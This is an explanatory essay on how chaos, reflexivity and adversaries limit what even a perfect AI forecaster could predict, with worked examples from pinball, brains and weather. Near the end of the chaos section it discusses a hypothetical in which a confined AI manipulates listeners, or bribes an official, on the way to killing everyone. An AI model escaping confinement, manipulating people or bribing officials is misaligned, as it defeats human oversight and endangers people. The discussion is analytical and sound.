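# Limits on superhuman foresight from chaos, reflexivity and adversaries

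## What would limit a forecaster who reasons perfectly?

Research on the limits of foresight examines how well any forecaster, however intelligent, could predict events, and how useful those predictions would be. Meteorologists, economists, game theorists and intelligence analysts have each worked on parts of the subject, mostly with human forecasters in mind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a newer reason for interest, because machines may come to reason far better than people do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. Such a system would reason very well, but that alone would not determine how much of the future it could predict.

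A thought experiment can separate the limits of reasoning from the limits of information. In it, an advisor instantly works out, without error, everything that follows from the information it has. Its only sources are the records, instruments and informants its owner can supply. It answers questions and recommends actions but takes none itself. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that only answers questions an oracle. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, contrasts it with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. According to the summary, people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended.

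The gravest misuse would be to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines this as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

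Some people hope to make a powerful system safe by letting it only answer questions. If advice alone could give its owner a decisive advantage, this restriction would not protect the owner's rivals. If the owner also needed weapons, industry and time, rivals could observe the buildup and respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists new kinds of weapons and much better strategic decision-making as possible routes to a decisive advantage, but doubts that anyone will build a sufficient lead, partly because rivals could steal the system. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means holding off the best-resourced state attackers, so a rival might soon have a copy of the same advisor.

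A decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could pinpoint all of a rival's hardened mobile nuclear launchers. Finding launchers requires only inference, so the fact that an advisor does not act is not enough to rule out a decisive advantage from its advice. The task is difficult because the rival moves and hides the launchers. The stakes are high even if nobody knows how accurate the advisor is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy" and that a race could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken.

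### What perfect reasoning leaves out

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object, and to which nothing, past or future, would be uncertain. A forecaster who reasons perfectly would still lack such complete data. Its forecasts could also fail because the question has no determinate answer or because an opponent adapts.

The formal model of perfect reasoning is AIXI, an idealized agent that Genewein and colleagues place at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. By definition, it achieves the best average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run it, and real systems can only approximate it. No real system could reliably foresee what AIXI could not foresee with the same information. Even AIXI has to learn from observation, and the theory sets a maximum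 on how efficiently any system can learn from data. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a similar view when considering where self-improving AI might level off. An optimal reasoner would still need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose unbalanced games, and might face intractable prediction problems in domains that are chaotic or full of other agents. Ord lists these limits in passing and does not try to measure them.

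More data may not solve the data problem, as the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Suppose a pollster asks a random sample a yes-or-no question, 60% reply, and half of those say yes. Then at least 30% of the whole sample would say yes. The 40% who did not reply might all say yes or all say no, so the true share lies anywhere between 30% and 70%. A sample ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. Response rates in recent American election polls are commonly below 2%, so the range is more than 98 percentage points wide unless someone adds an assumption about the people who did not answer.

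A perfect reasoner would calculate the same range and could not narrow it by further thought. It could narrow it with a different kind of data, such as voting records, or with credible assumptions about who stays silent. In practice it would have plenty of both, so it would be less uncertain about an election than the 98 points suggest. Counterfactual outcomes are a harder case, because nobody can observe how a patient who received treatment A would have fared under treatment B. An advisor that recommends actions faces this problem with every recommendation. Dominitz and Manski are sceptical of current machine-learning systems in particular, but the arithmetic applies to any reasoner.

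Some questions have no settled answer yet, so no amount of data could reveal one. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay. An answer may also be unsettled because it depends on what the forecaster says. For example, whether depositors empty a bank tomorrow may depend on whether a trusted advisor announces tonight that they will.

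And some questions concern people who would rather the forecaster got them wrong. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe an AI that can anticipate everything except the responses to its own deployment. They then take up the obvious reply, that a sufficiently capable system would model the responses too, and give three reasons for thinking it would fail:

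- There are too many combinations of beliefs, goals and procedures to compute. Unlimited reasoning power disposes of this reason.
- Nobody has observed a world in which such a system operates at scale. This is a shortage of data, and reasoning does not cure it.
- People adapt to the prediction itself, so that making a forecast is already a move in the game. It is not obvious that any amount of computation removes this.

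Genewein and colleagues respond that AIXI is optimal over a set of tasks that includes computable environments containing other agents, so an ideal learner need not have the blind spot in principle. That seems right, though the learner would still need experience of how people react to it.

Irreducible uncertainty is what remains after perfect reasoning from all obtainable information. The rest is reducible, meaning that better reasoning, or data somebody could actually collect, would remove it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome may be hard to predict from what researchers can currently measure without being unpredictable in itself, and that life trajectories might one day be trivial to predict. A record of failed forecasts therefore cannot prove that uncertainty is irreducible, but it also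 gives no reason to expect that anyone will find the missing measurement.

### Scoring a forecast

Here, a forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Its horizon is how far ahead it looks. A forecasting method also has a horizon, the point past which it does no better than the baseline. The baseline is the simple forecast that any serious method has to beat, often a historical frequency. If rain has fallen on 30% of November days, the baseline is 30% for every day next November. An edge is the amount by which one party's forecasts or decisions beat a rival's. A superb forecaster can lack an edge because the rival is equally good or because nobody can beat the baseline. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect that even sophisticated agents won't beat the baseline at long horizons.

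Two common checks on a set of forecasts are calibration and the Brier score. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, on the same five events.

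| Event | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's squared gap | Omar's forecast | Omar's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.102** |

Ruth gives every event the same 40%. Two of the five happen, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Omar's do, and he scores much better, even though he thought event E was more likely than not and it didn't happen. If he had given E 100%, his squared gap there would have been 1 and his score 0.23, only slightly better than Ruth's, so one confident mistake can erase nearly all of a forecaster's advantage.

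The squaring has a purpose. Dominitz and Manski note that the mean is the best prediction when squared errors measure the loss, and for an event that either happens or does not, the mean is simply its probability. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best to state an honest probability. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when q equals p, leaving only the first term. If the chance of rain given the best available information is 30%, a perfect reasoner will still score 0.21 on average, and only new information can lower that.

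### What a forecast is worth

Even a forecast that scores well has value only if it changes a decision, and the size of the benefit depends on what the decision-maker could have done without it.

Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience, getting wet causes 4, and the chance of rain each day is 30%. Never carrying the umbrella causes 1.2 units a day on average (30% of 4), and always carrying it causes 1, so without a forecast it is better to always carry it. Someone with perfect foresight carries it only on rainy days, which causes 0.3 units a day on average. Perfect foresight therefore saves 0.7 units a day, and no forecaster, however intelligent, can save more.

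Imperfect forecasts are worth less than perfect ones, and sometimes nothing. Carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose one forecaster can sort the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with 10%. The listener now leaves the umbrella at home on half the days, and the average loss falls from 1 to 0.7, so the forecasts are worth 0.3. Another forecaster gives one day in ten a 66% chance of rain and the rest 26%. These forecasts have a better (lower) Brier score than the 30% baseline, 0.196 against 0.21, but they are worth nothing to the listener, who still carries the umbrella every day because every forecast is above 25%.

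Higher stakes do not necessarily make foresight more valuable. If getting wet were a loss of 400 instead of 4, perfect foresight would still be worth 0.7, because always carrying the umbrella would still limit the loss to 1. Foresight is most valuable when no easy precaution covers every case. It is worth nothing to someone who cannot act on it, such as a person who has no umbrella and cannot stay indoors. Similarly, a state with no means of striking mobile launchers gains little from a perfect advisor that can locate them.

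### Chaos, reflexivity and adversaries

Chaos, reflexivity and adversaries can prevent even a forecaster who reasons perfectly from making useful predictions. Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so small measurement errors eventually ruin the forecast. A reflexive prediction changes the probability of the event it predicts, as when an election forecast brings out the underdog's supporters. An adversary gains when the forecaster fails, and may randomize, hide or deceive to cause that failure.

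Of these limits, writers on superintelligence have argued most directly about chaos. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that it limits some abilities at any level of intelligence. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. The umbrella example shows how both could be right, since an advisor's inability to predict something matters only to the extent that the owner's decisions depend on that prediction.

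The three limits differ in how the world responds to the forecaster. A storm takes the same course whether or not anyone has forecast it. A reflexive audience reacts to the forecast without setting out to defeat it, and its reaction can make the forecast come true or prove it false. An adversary deliberately works against the forecaster. The value of keeping a forecast secret therefore depends on the limit. Secrecy doesn't help with chaos. It prevents a reflexive reaction, at least until the owner acts on the forecast and others notice. It helps only partly against an adversary, because a state can bury its launchers or move them at random without having heard a forecast.

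## How fast does chaos wear out a forecast?

Chaos can ruin a forecast even in a deterministic system, where each state can lead to only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) therefore warns against confusing determinism with predictability. The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the example of a cyclone, where an observational error of a tenth of a degree makes the place of landfall look random. In a 1963 paper, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported the same sensitivity to small errors in a simple model of moving air, and histories of chaos usually begin with that paper.

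The logistic map shows the effect using only arithmetic. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats this step on each result. The two runs below start from numbers that differ by one ten-thousandth.

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
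| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

Suppose the true starting number is 0.2000 and a forecaster measures it as 0.2001. The forecast is excellent at step 4, but at step 13 it is 0.74 when the true value is almost zero.

The gap shrinks at some steps but doubles on average, and repeated multiplication soon produces enormous numbers. The encyclopedia illustrates this with pennies on a checkerboard. If each square holds one penny more than the last, the final square holds 64. If each holds about 2.7 times as many as the last, the final square holds more than 10²⁷. The gap in the logistic map cannot grow that far, because x always stays between 0 and 1. Once the gap is about as wide as that range, the forecast is no better than the baseline.

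### The horizon formula

Let δ be the error in the measured starting state and λ the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. After a time t, the error is roughly δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast remains useful until the time T at which

δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

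*Predictability*, a review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that T depends mostly on λ and only very weakly on δ and Δ. If measurement becomes ten times better, T rises by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however good the measurement was before. The fifth tenfold improvement may be much harder to achieve than the first, but it adds the same amount of time. To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square the ratio Δ/δ. Someone who now measures to a thousandth of the tolerable error would need to measure to a millionth of it, and to a trillionth to double the horizon again.

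Perfect reasoning would partly help. An advisor that reasons perfectly makes no rounding errors, and with enough data it might find better equations than anyone else has. It could also combine many past readings into a better estimate of the present state. These improvements all reduce the effective starting error, so they extend the forecast only logarithmically. An advisor whose starting error is a hundredth of its rival's can forecast only 4.6/λ further ahead. That gain could be valuable if λ is small, but trivial if λ is large.

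### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table, which is flat and frictionless and has three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. The derivation follows two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. The disk is curved, so the balls strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
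2. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L before they reach the next disk, and by then they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With these dimensions, 2L/R is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. At that rate, an initial gap of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so one ball can hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it.

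In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by about 1.4 bounces. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let us forecast about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate, which could locate the ball to within an atom's width, would add fewer than nine more.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum on the combined uncertainty in an object's position and momentum. For anything as heavy as a pinball, that minimum is much smaller than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the quantum limit. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate the minimum for billiard balls. The uncertainty in how squarely two balls will meet is at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, less than a millionth of an atom's width. In their example, the balls travel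 a metre between collisions, so the error grows about seventyfold each time. After eight collisions, quantum uncertainty is large enough to affect which ball is hit next.

For an 80-gram pinball moving at one metre per second, their formula gives a starting uncertainty of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the forecast lasts about 22 bounces instead of 12. The correction makes the starting error some six million times smaller but adds only ten bounces, so Heninger's conclusion still holds. On a real table, vibration and flaws in the ball would end the forecast much sooner.

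A full quantum calculation would not make the ball predictable either. As Heninger explains, it would represent the ball as a small packet of possible positions. The packet's centre follows the ordinary path, while the packet widens at the same exponential rate as the classical error. After enough bounces the packet covers the whole table, and the calculation gives only a probability for each place. Chaos can therefore magnify quantum uncertainty, which no reasoning or measurement could remove, until it limits what anyone can predict about a large object.

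### What stays predictable

The horizon formula applies to forecasts of a system's exact state, and many useful forecasts don't require predicting it. A forecaster who has measured the logistic map's starting value to four decimal places cannot predict x at step 50. But from almost any starting point, x spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. A forecaster who gives those frequencies as the probabilities for step 50 will be well calibrated, and nobody with the same measurements will do better.

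Heninger and Johnson note that frequencies drift unpredictably in some chaotic systems, and that others can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. A forecaster then can't be sure of the baseline. But some regularities, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy is spread across large and small eddies, persist even in very disorderly systems.

Conserved quantities also stay predictable. Nothing on Heninger's table changes the ball's speed, so a forecaster who has lost track of the ball's position and direction still knows how fast it is going.

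Slow variables can stay predictable long after fast ones have become unpredictable. In *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues linked two copies of Lorenz's model, one running ten times as fast as the other. Tiny errors in the combined system grew at the fast copy's rate, but once the error in the fast copy had reached its maximum, the error in the slow copy grew only at the slow copy's own rate. They found much the same in a toy atmosphere with 36 slow variables and 360 fast ones, where the growth rate fell from 9.9 for very small errors to about 0.5 for large ones. An error grows tenfold in 0.23 units of time at the first rate and in 4.6 at the second.

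For a system like this, the simple formula gives too short a horizon because it applies the fastest growth rate throughout. A more accurate version lets λ change with the size of the error and adds up the time spent at each size, which gives a longer horizon for the slow, large-scale features. It also makes very precise measurement look even less worthwhile, since shrinking an error that is already tiny adds only the short time it takes to grow back at the fast rate. The weather has both fast and slow parts, which is one reason its limits need separate treatment.

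### Fast chaos and slow chaos

Knowing that a system is chaotic is little help in judging whether to worry about a forecast, because errors grow at very different rates in different chaotic systems. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) reports that numerical simulations of the inner planets give a Lyapunov time, or 1/λ, of 5 million years. At that rate, a small initial error grows by about 0.002% over a century, which anyone planning a space mission can ignore.

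Over much longer periods the chaos does matter. Even if astronomers knew the planets' positions to a billionth of the error they could tolerate, they could forecast them only about 100 million years ahead. Yet the simulated orbits remain remarkably stable for billions of years. Mogavero and colleagues find strong evidence that this is because certain combinations of the orbital variables are nearly conserved, which keeps the orbits from wandering far. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident about the general shape of Earth's orbit long after losing track of where Earth is on it.

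Turbulent flows become unpredictable much faster. In *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, Boffetta and Musacchio (2017) simulated pairs of flows from almost identical starts and measured how quickly they separated. The Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which tiny differences grow, rose with the Reynolds number, which measures a flow's inertia relative to its viscosity. It rose faster than the standard scaling argument predicts. But a higher Reynolds number also widens the difference in speed between the slowest and fastest motions, so some predictability survives even when chaos is strong.

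Chaos can be fast in biological systems too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by a group that studies the future of AI, cites measurements from a network of guinea-pig neurons and from human brains during epileptic seizures. The last column of the table is calculated from the horizon formula.

| System | Time for an error to double | Time gained from tenfold better measurement |
|---|---|---|
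| Guinea-pig neurons | 5–10 milliseconds | 17–33 milliseconds |
| Human brain during a seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 1–1.7 seconds |
| Simplified pinball | 0.4 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Inner planets | 3.5 million years | 11.5 million years |

Some events, such as earthquakes, are hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts thinks errors in a forecast of the mantle's slow churning are unlikely to grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years, so chaos there does not prevent anyone from predicting next year's earthquakes. The difficulty is that nobody can measure conditions inside a fault well, and rock breaks very quickly once it starts. Better instruments might greatly improve the measurements, which makes earthquakes a more promising subject for a superhuman advisor than pinball.

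### Chaos in the brain

Most plans depend more on how people behave than on how planets move, so it matters whether chaos makes people unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) claims that where a brain behaves chaotically, even a copy as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

There is good evidence that parts of the nervous system can be chaotic. Single neurons fire regularly in some conditions and chaotically in others. In salamanders and people, the retina responds the same way to each flash of a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes per second, its response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that first processes smells is normally chaotic, but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned.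 The evidence for whole brains is weaker. It is clear that epileptic seizures show chaos, but researchers disagree about whether ordinary scalp recordings show chaos or just noise.

These measurements support the one-second figure only in part, because the horizon depends on how accurate the copy is at the start as well as on how fast errors double. If errors double every 10 milliseconds, as in the slower of the guinea-pig figures, 100 doublings in a second would multiply an error by about 10³⁰, and no copy could be accurate enough to remain useful. At the rate measured in seizures, a copy accurate to one part in a million would go badly wrong after 20 doublings, which would take 6 to 10 seconds. Nobody has a comparable figure for a healthy person's whole brain during ordinary activity.

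The claim is also about the detailed activity of neurons, and behaviour may be much easier to forecast. AI Impacts says the strong version, in which nothing about a person is predictable far ahead, is false for three reasons. The parts of the brain that matter for a given action may not be behaving chaotically. Where they are, the frequencies may still be stable. And people can use their own similarly built brains to guess what someone else will do.

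People with a goal correct their deviations from it, so small disturbances shrink instead of growing. For example, a colleague who has arrived at nine every weekday for a year will probably arrive at nine tomorrow, because if she oversleeps she will hurry, and if the bus is late she will take a taxi. We can predict this even though no simulation could follow the firing of her neurons that far ahead.

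Something similar may happen inside the brain. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter consulted 14 experts on complex systems for *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*. Several observe that brains, unlike hurricanes, have many mechanisms that return them to a working state, and one, Kanaka Rajan, adds that neural circuits can turn down their own chaos when they attend to a stimulus. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the heads of twenty people over 3 to 12 days as they socialized, slept and used their devices. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing, and bursts of chaotic activity accompanied changes of behaviour. If this pattern is general, a forecaster would do well while a person continues an activity and worse around the time they switch to another.

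Chaos probably matters most when a choice is nearly balanced or depends on exact timing. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the nerve signals behind a coin toss vary by about a millisecond, enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn. They present this as a plausibility argument and admit that it leaves out significant factors. If they are right, an advisor might know days ahead that a team captain will toss a coin at noon on Saturday but be unable to predict how it will land.

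Heninger and Johnson infer that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers on AI fear, because an advisor could not try a thousand phrasings on an exact replica of someone and pick the one certain to work. A commenter on their essay replies that people are easy to manipulate and that ordinary humans already do this well. Both points seem right. Persuasion that works on most people most of the time needs only good generalizations about people, and chaos does not rule those out.

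### From chaos to a ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson's argument that chaos limits even a superintelligence has roughly these steps:

1. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially.
2. Some error always remains, because instruments and theories are imperfect and quantum uncertainty sets a minimum.
3. Past some horizon, therefore, no intelligence can predict what the system will do in detail.
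4. Skill at many tasks depends on predicting the results of one's own actions.
5. Many of the systems people care about are chaotic, at least in part.
6. Skill at tasks involving those systems therefore has a ceiling, and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

The first three steps are sound if the forecast is about details and λ is the right growth rate for errors of the size that matters. The fifth step is well supported for fluids. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is harder to establish for markets, ecosystems and brains, and suspects that markets are hard to predict mainly because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears.

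The fourth step is the weakest, as pinball shows. Heninger observes that skilled players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it out of the chaotic part of the table as much as they can. Nobody can predict 30 bounces among the disks, but a player who avoids the disks doesn't have to, and the calculation sets no particular limit on that player's score. It may also be possible to avoid the chaotic parts of other systems, or to control those systems with frequent small corrections.

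Critics also object that the argument proves too much. It uses no facts about superintelligence, so if it showed that chaos prevents a superintelligence from succeeding at ambitious plans, it would show the same about humans. Yet humans have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon despite chaos. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence alone, the argument needs the further premise that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show. A convincing case would have to explain why human science should stop making large advances soon, and rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems that remain.

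The objection defeats the broad claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level. Heninger and Johnson don't quite make that claim. They say that many tasks surely leave ample room to exceed human ability, and AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. The objection doesn't affect Heninger and Johnson's more modest claim, that particular predictions have a ceiling no intelligence can raise. Humans face the same ceilings and succeed anyway, mostly by making plans that don't depend on such predictions.

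An advisor could do the same. Another commenter suggests that the owner of a trustworthy oracle would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos does rule out one kind of plan, which AI Impacts attributes to oral tradition among people who worry about AI. In the story, a confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a chain of consequences too intricate for any human to follow ends with factories that kill everyone. Every step would have to go exactly as predicted, and a chaotic system somewhere along the way would prevent that. A plan to bribe an official is much more likely to work, because it needs only a few predictions and the AI may be able to try another official if the first refuses.

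## Is there a fixed limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast?

Weather is the best-measured test of a claimed limit on foresight, because forecasters publish predictions for the whole planet every day and soon learn how accurate they were. They often score a forecast by the correlation between the predicted and actual pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, after subtracting what is normal for the season. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and by convention a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that, by this measure, the best forecasts were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days three decades later. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricanes' positions had smaller errors in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990. Many meteorologists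 nevertheless expect this progress to stop at about two weeks, however good the instruments and computers become.

### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

The theoretical case for a fixed limit goes back to Lorenz (1969), *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error will become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that reducing the error cannot lengthen this time.

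Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses a storm to explain the idea. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. If someone could observe the storm perfectly but not the eddies, their forecast would therefore fail first for the eddies, then for the clouds, and eventually for the storm.

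A short calculation shows why the total time is finite:

1. In the standard theory of turbulence, which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) summarizes, the typical speed of an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(1/3).
2. An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time.
3. Suppose that once the forecast has lost the eddies of one size, it loses those twice as large after one turnover of the larger eddies.
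4. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …), which is τ/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7τ.

| Largest eddies that the forecaster has wrong at the start | Time until the largest eddies of all are lost |
|---|---|
| 1/2 the largest size | 1.00τ |
| 1/4 | 1.63τ |
| 1/8 | 2.03τ |
| 1/16 | 2.28τ |
| 1/1,024 | 2.68τ |
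| Infinitely small | 2.70τ |

Instruments that resolved eddies 1/1,024 the size of the largest, instead of 1/16, would extend the forecast by 0.4τ. Further improvement in resolution could add at most about 0.03τ.

In ordinary chaos, better data always buys more time. The Lyapunov exponent λ stays the same as the starting error δ shrinks, so the horizon, (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), has no maximum. In turbulence, smaller errors grow faster. Boffetta and colleagues equate the doubling time of an error in speed with the turnover time of eddies that move at about that speed, which is proportional to the speed squared. The growth rate is then C/δ² for some constant C, and the horizon becomes

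T = (Δ² − δ²)/2C

As δ shrinks to zero, T rises only to Δ²/2C.

Real air has a smallest eddy size, below which viscosity smooths out the motion. For errors smaller than that, the ordinary formula applies again, but *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* explains that 1/λ is then roughly the turnover time of the smallest eddies. Making the data ten times more accurate therefore barely lengthens a forecast of several days. Even tracking every eddy might not be enough. UC San Diego's *You Didn't See It Coming* describes theoretical models of turbulence in which the random motion of molecules changes the large-scale pattern after a definite time.

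### Objections to the argument

The calculation is a physical argument, not a proof. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion have a horizon that better data cannot extend. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) conclude in *Butterfly effects* that the famous butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction would damp out so small a disturbance. They may be right, but the general argument doesn't depend on butterflies, because forecasters also fail to observe countless larger disturbances, such as individual clouds.

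A more serious objection concerns the factor of 0.63, which depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that critics mainly object to Lorenz's emphasis on a division that doesn't suit large weather systems. Aircraft measurements described in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) show that energy falls off much more steeply among patterns wider than about 500 to 1,000 km. With that steeper division, eddies of different sizes all take about the same time to turn over. Each halving of the smallest observed eddy then adds as much forecast time as the last, just as in ordinary chaos. Below 500 km the energy falls off more gently and the series converges again, so the total is still finite, but 2.7 is not the right multiple for the real atmosphere.

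*Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) traces the series based on turnover times to Douglas Lilly, who proposed it in the early 1970s, and finds no constant factor of 0.63 in Lorenz's own numbers. It also shows that whether the sum is finite depends on how the calculation divides up the eddy sizes. The sum is finite if each size is half the one above. But if an error had to pass through eddies of size 1/100, 1/99, 1/98 and so on, and each step took a full turnover, the total time would grow without limit as the starting eddies became smaller. That seems less realistic, since an eddy should disturb one that is only 1% larger in much less than a full turnover. Still, the paper makes a good case that neither formula establishes a particular number of days.

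### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1966 Jule Charney and other meteorologists used an early computer model of the atmosphere to estimate that errors double every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, which was enough to ruin a forecast given the quality of the data at the time.

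That calculation was for ordinary chaos, in which data ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by almost 17 days. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, explains that this was too hopeful because the early models left out the small motions in which errors grow fastest. Lorenz's 1969 model included motions from 38 metres to 40,000 km across and gave a limit of 16.8 days for the largest. This was close enough to Charney's figure that later writers often credited Lorenz with the two-week limit.

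Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with much better models. They used the European centre's 9-km model to run groups of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates in winter and summer. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the data in one set of forecasts, and by a tenth as much in the other. The first set had drifted as far apart as they could after 10 to 12 days, and the second after 14 to 15. Reducing the starting error tenfold gained 3 to 5 days.

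Their results closely fit a simple equation in which ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The αε term is ordinary exponential growth. The β term represents small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, which keep adding error even when ε is almost zero. When Zhang and colleagues set the starting error in this equation to one part in ten billion, the forecast lasted only hours or minutes longer. But they estimate that cutting the error in today's starting data by 20% could add a day, and cutting it by half could add two.

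The limit also depends on the size of the weather pattern. Even with the nearly perfect starting data, the forecasts lost features smaller than 200 km in under 3 days, those smaller than 400 km in under 5, and those smaller than 1,000 km in under 10. Local showers depend on smaller features than a heatwave does, so they can't be forecast as far ahead.

In Penn State's announcement of the results, *Predictability limit*, Zhang said the team believed it had found the limit. But the experiment measured how fast forecasts from the same model diverge from each other, so it gives the right answer only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that finer models would probably show faster growth at small scales. They also limit their claim to single forecasts of the weather at a particular moment. Forecasts that give probabilities can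 beat the baseline for longer, especially for slow, large-scale patterns. An advisor who can't say whether it will rain in Paris three weeks from today could therefore still give useful odds that the week will be warmer than normal.

### A month of skill, found with hindsight

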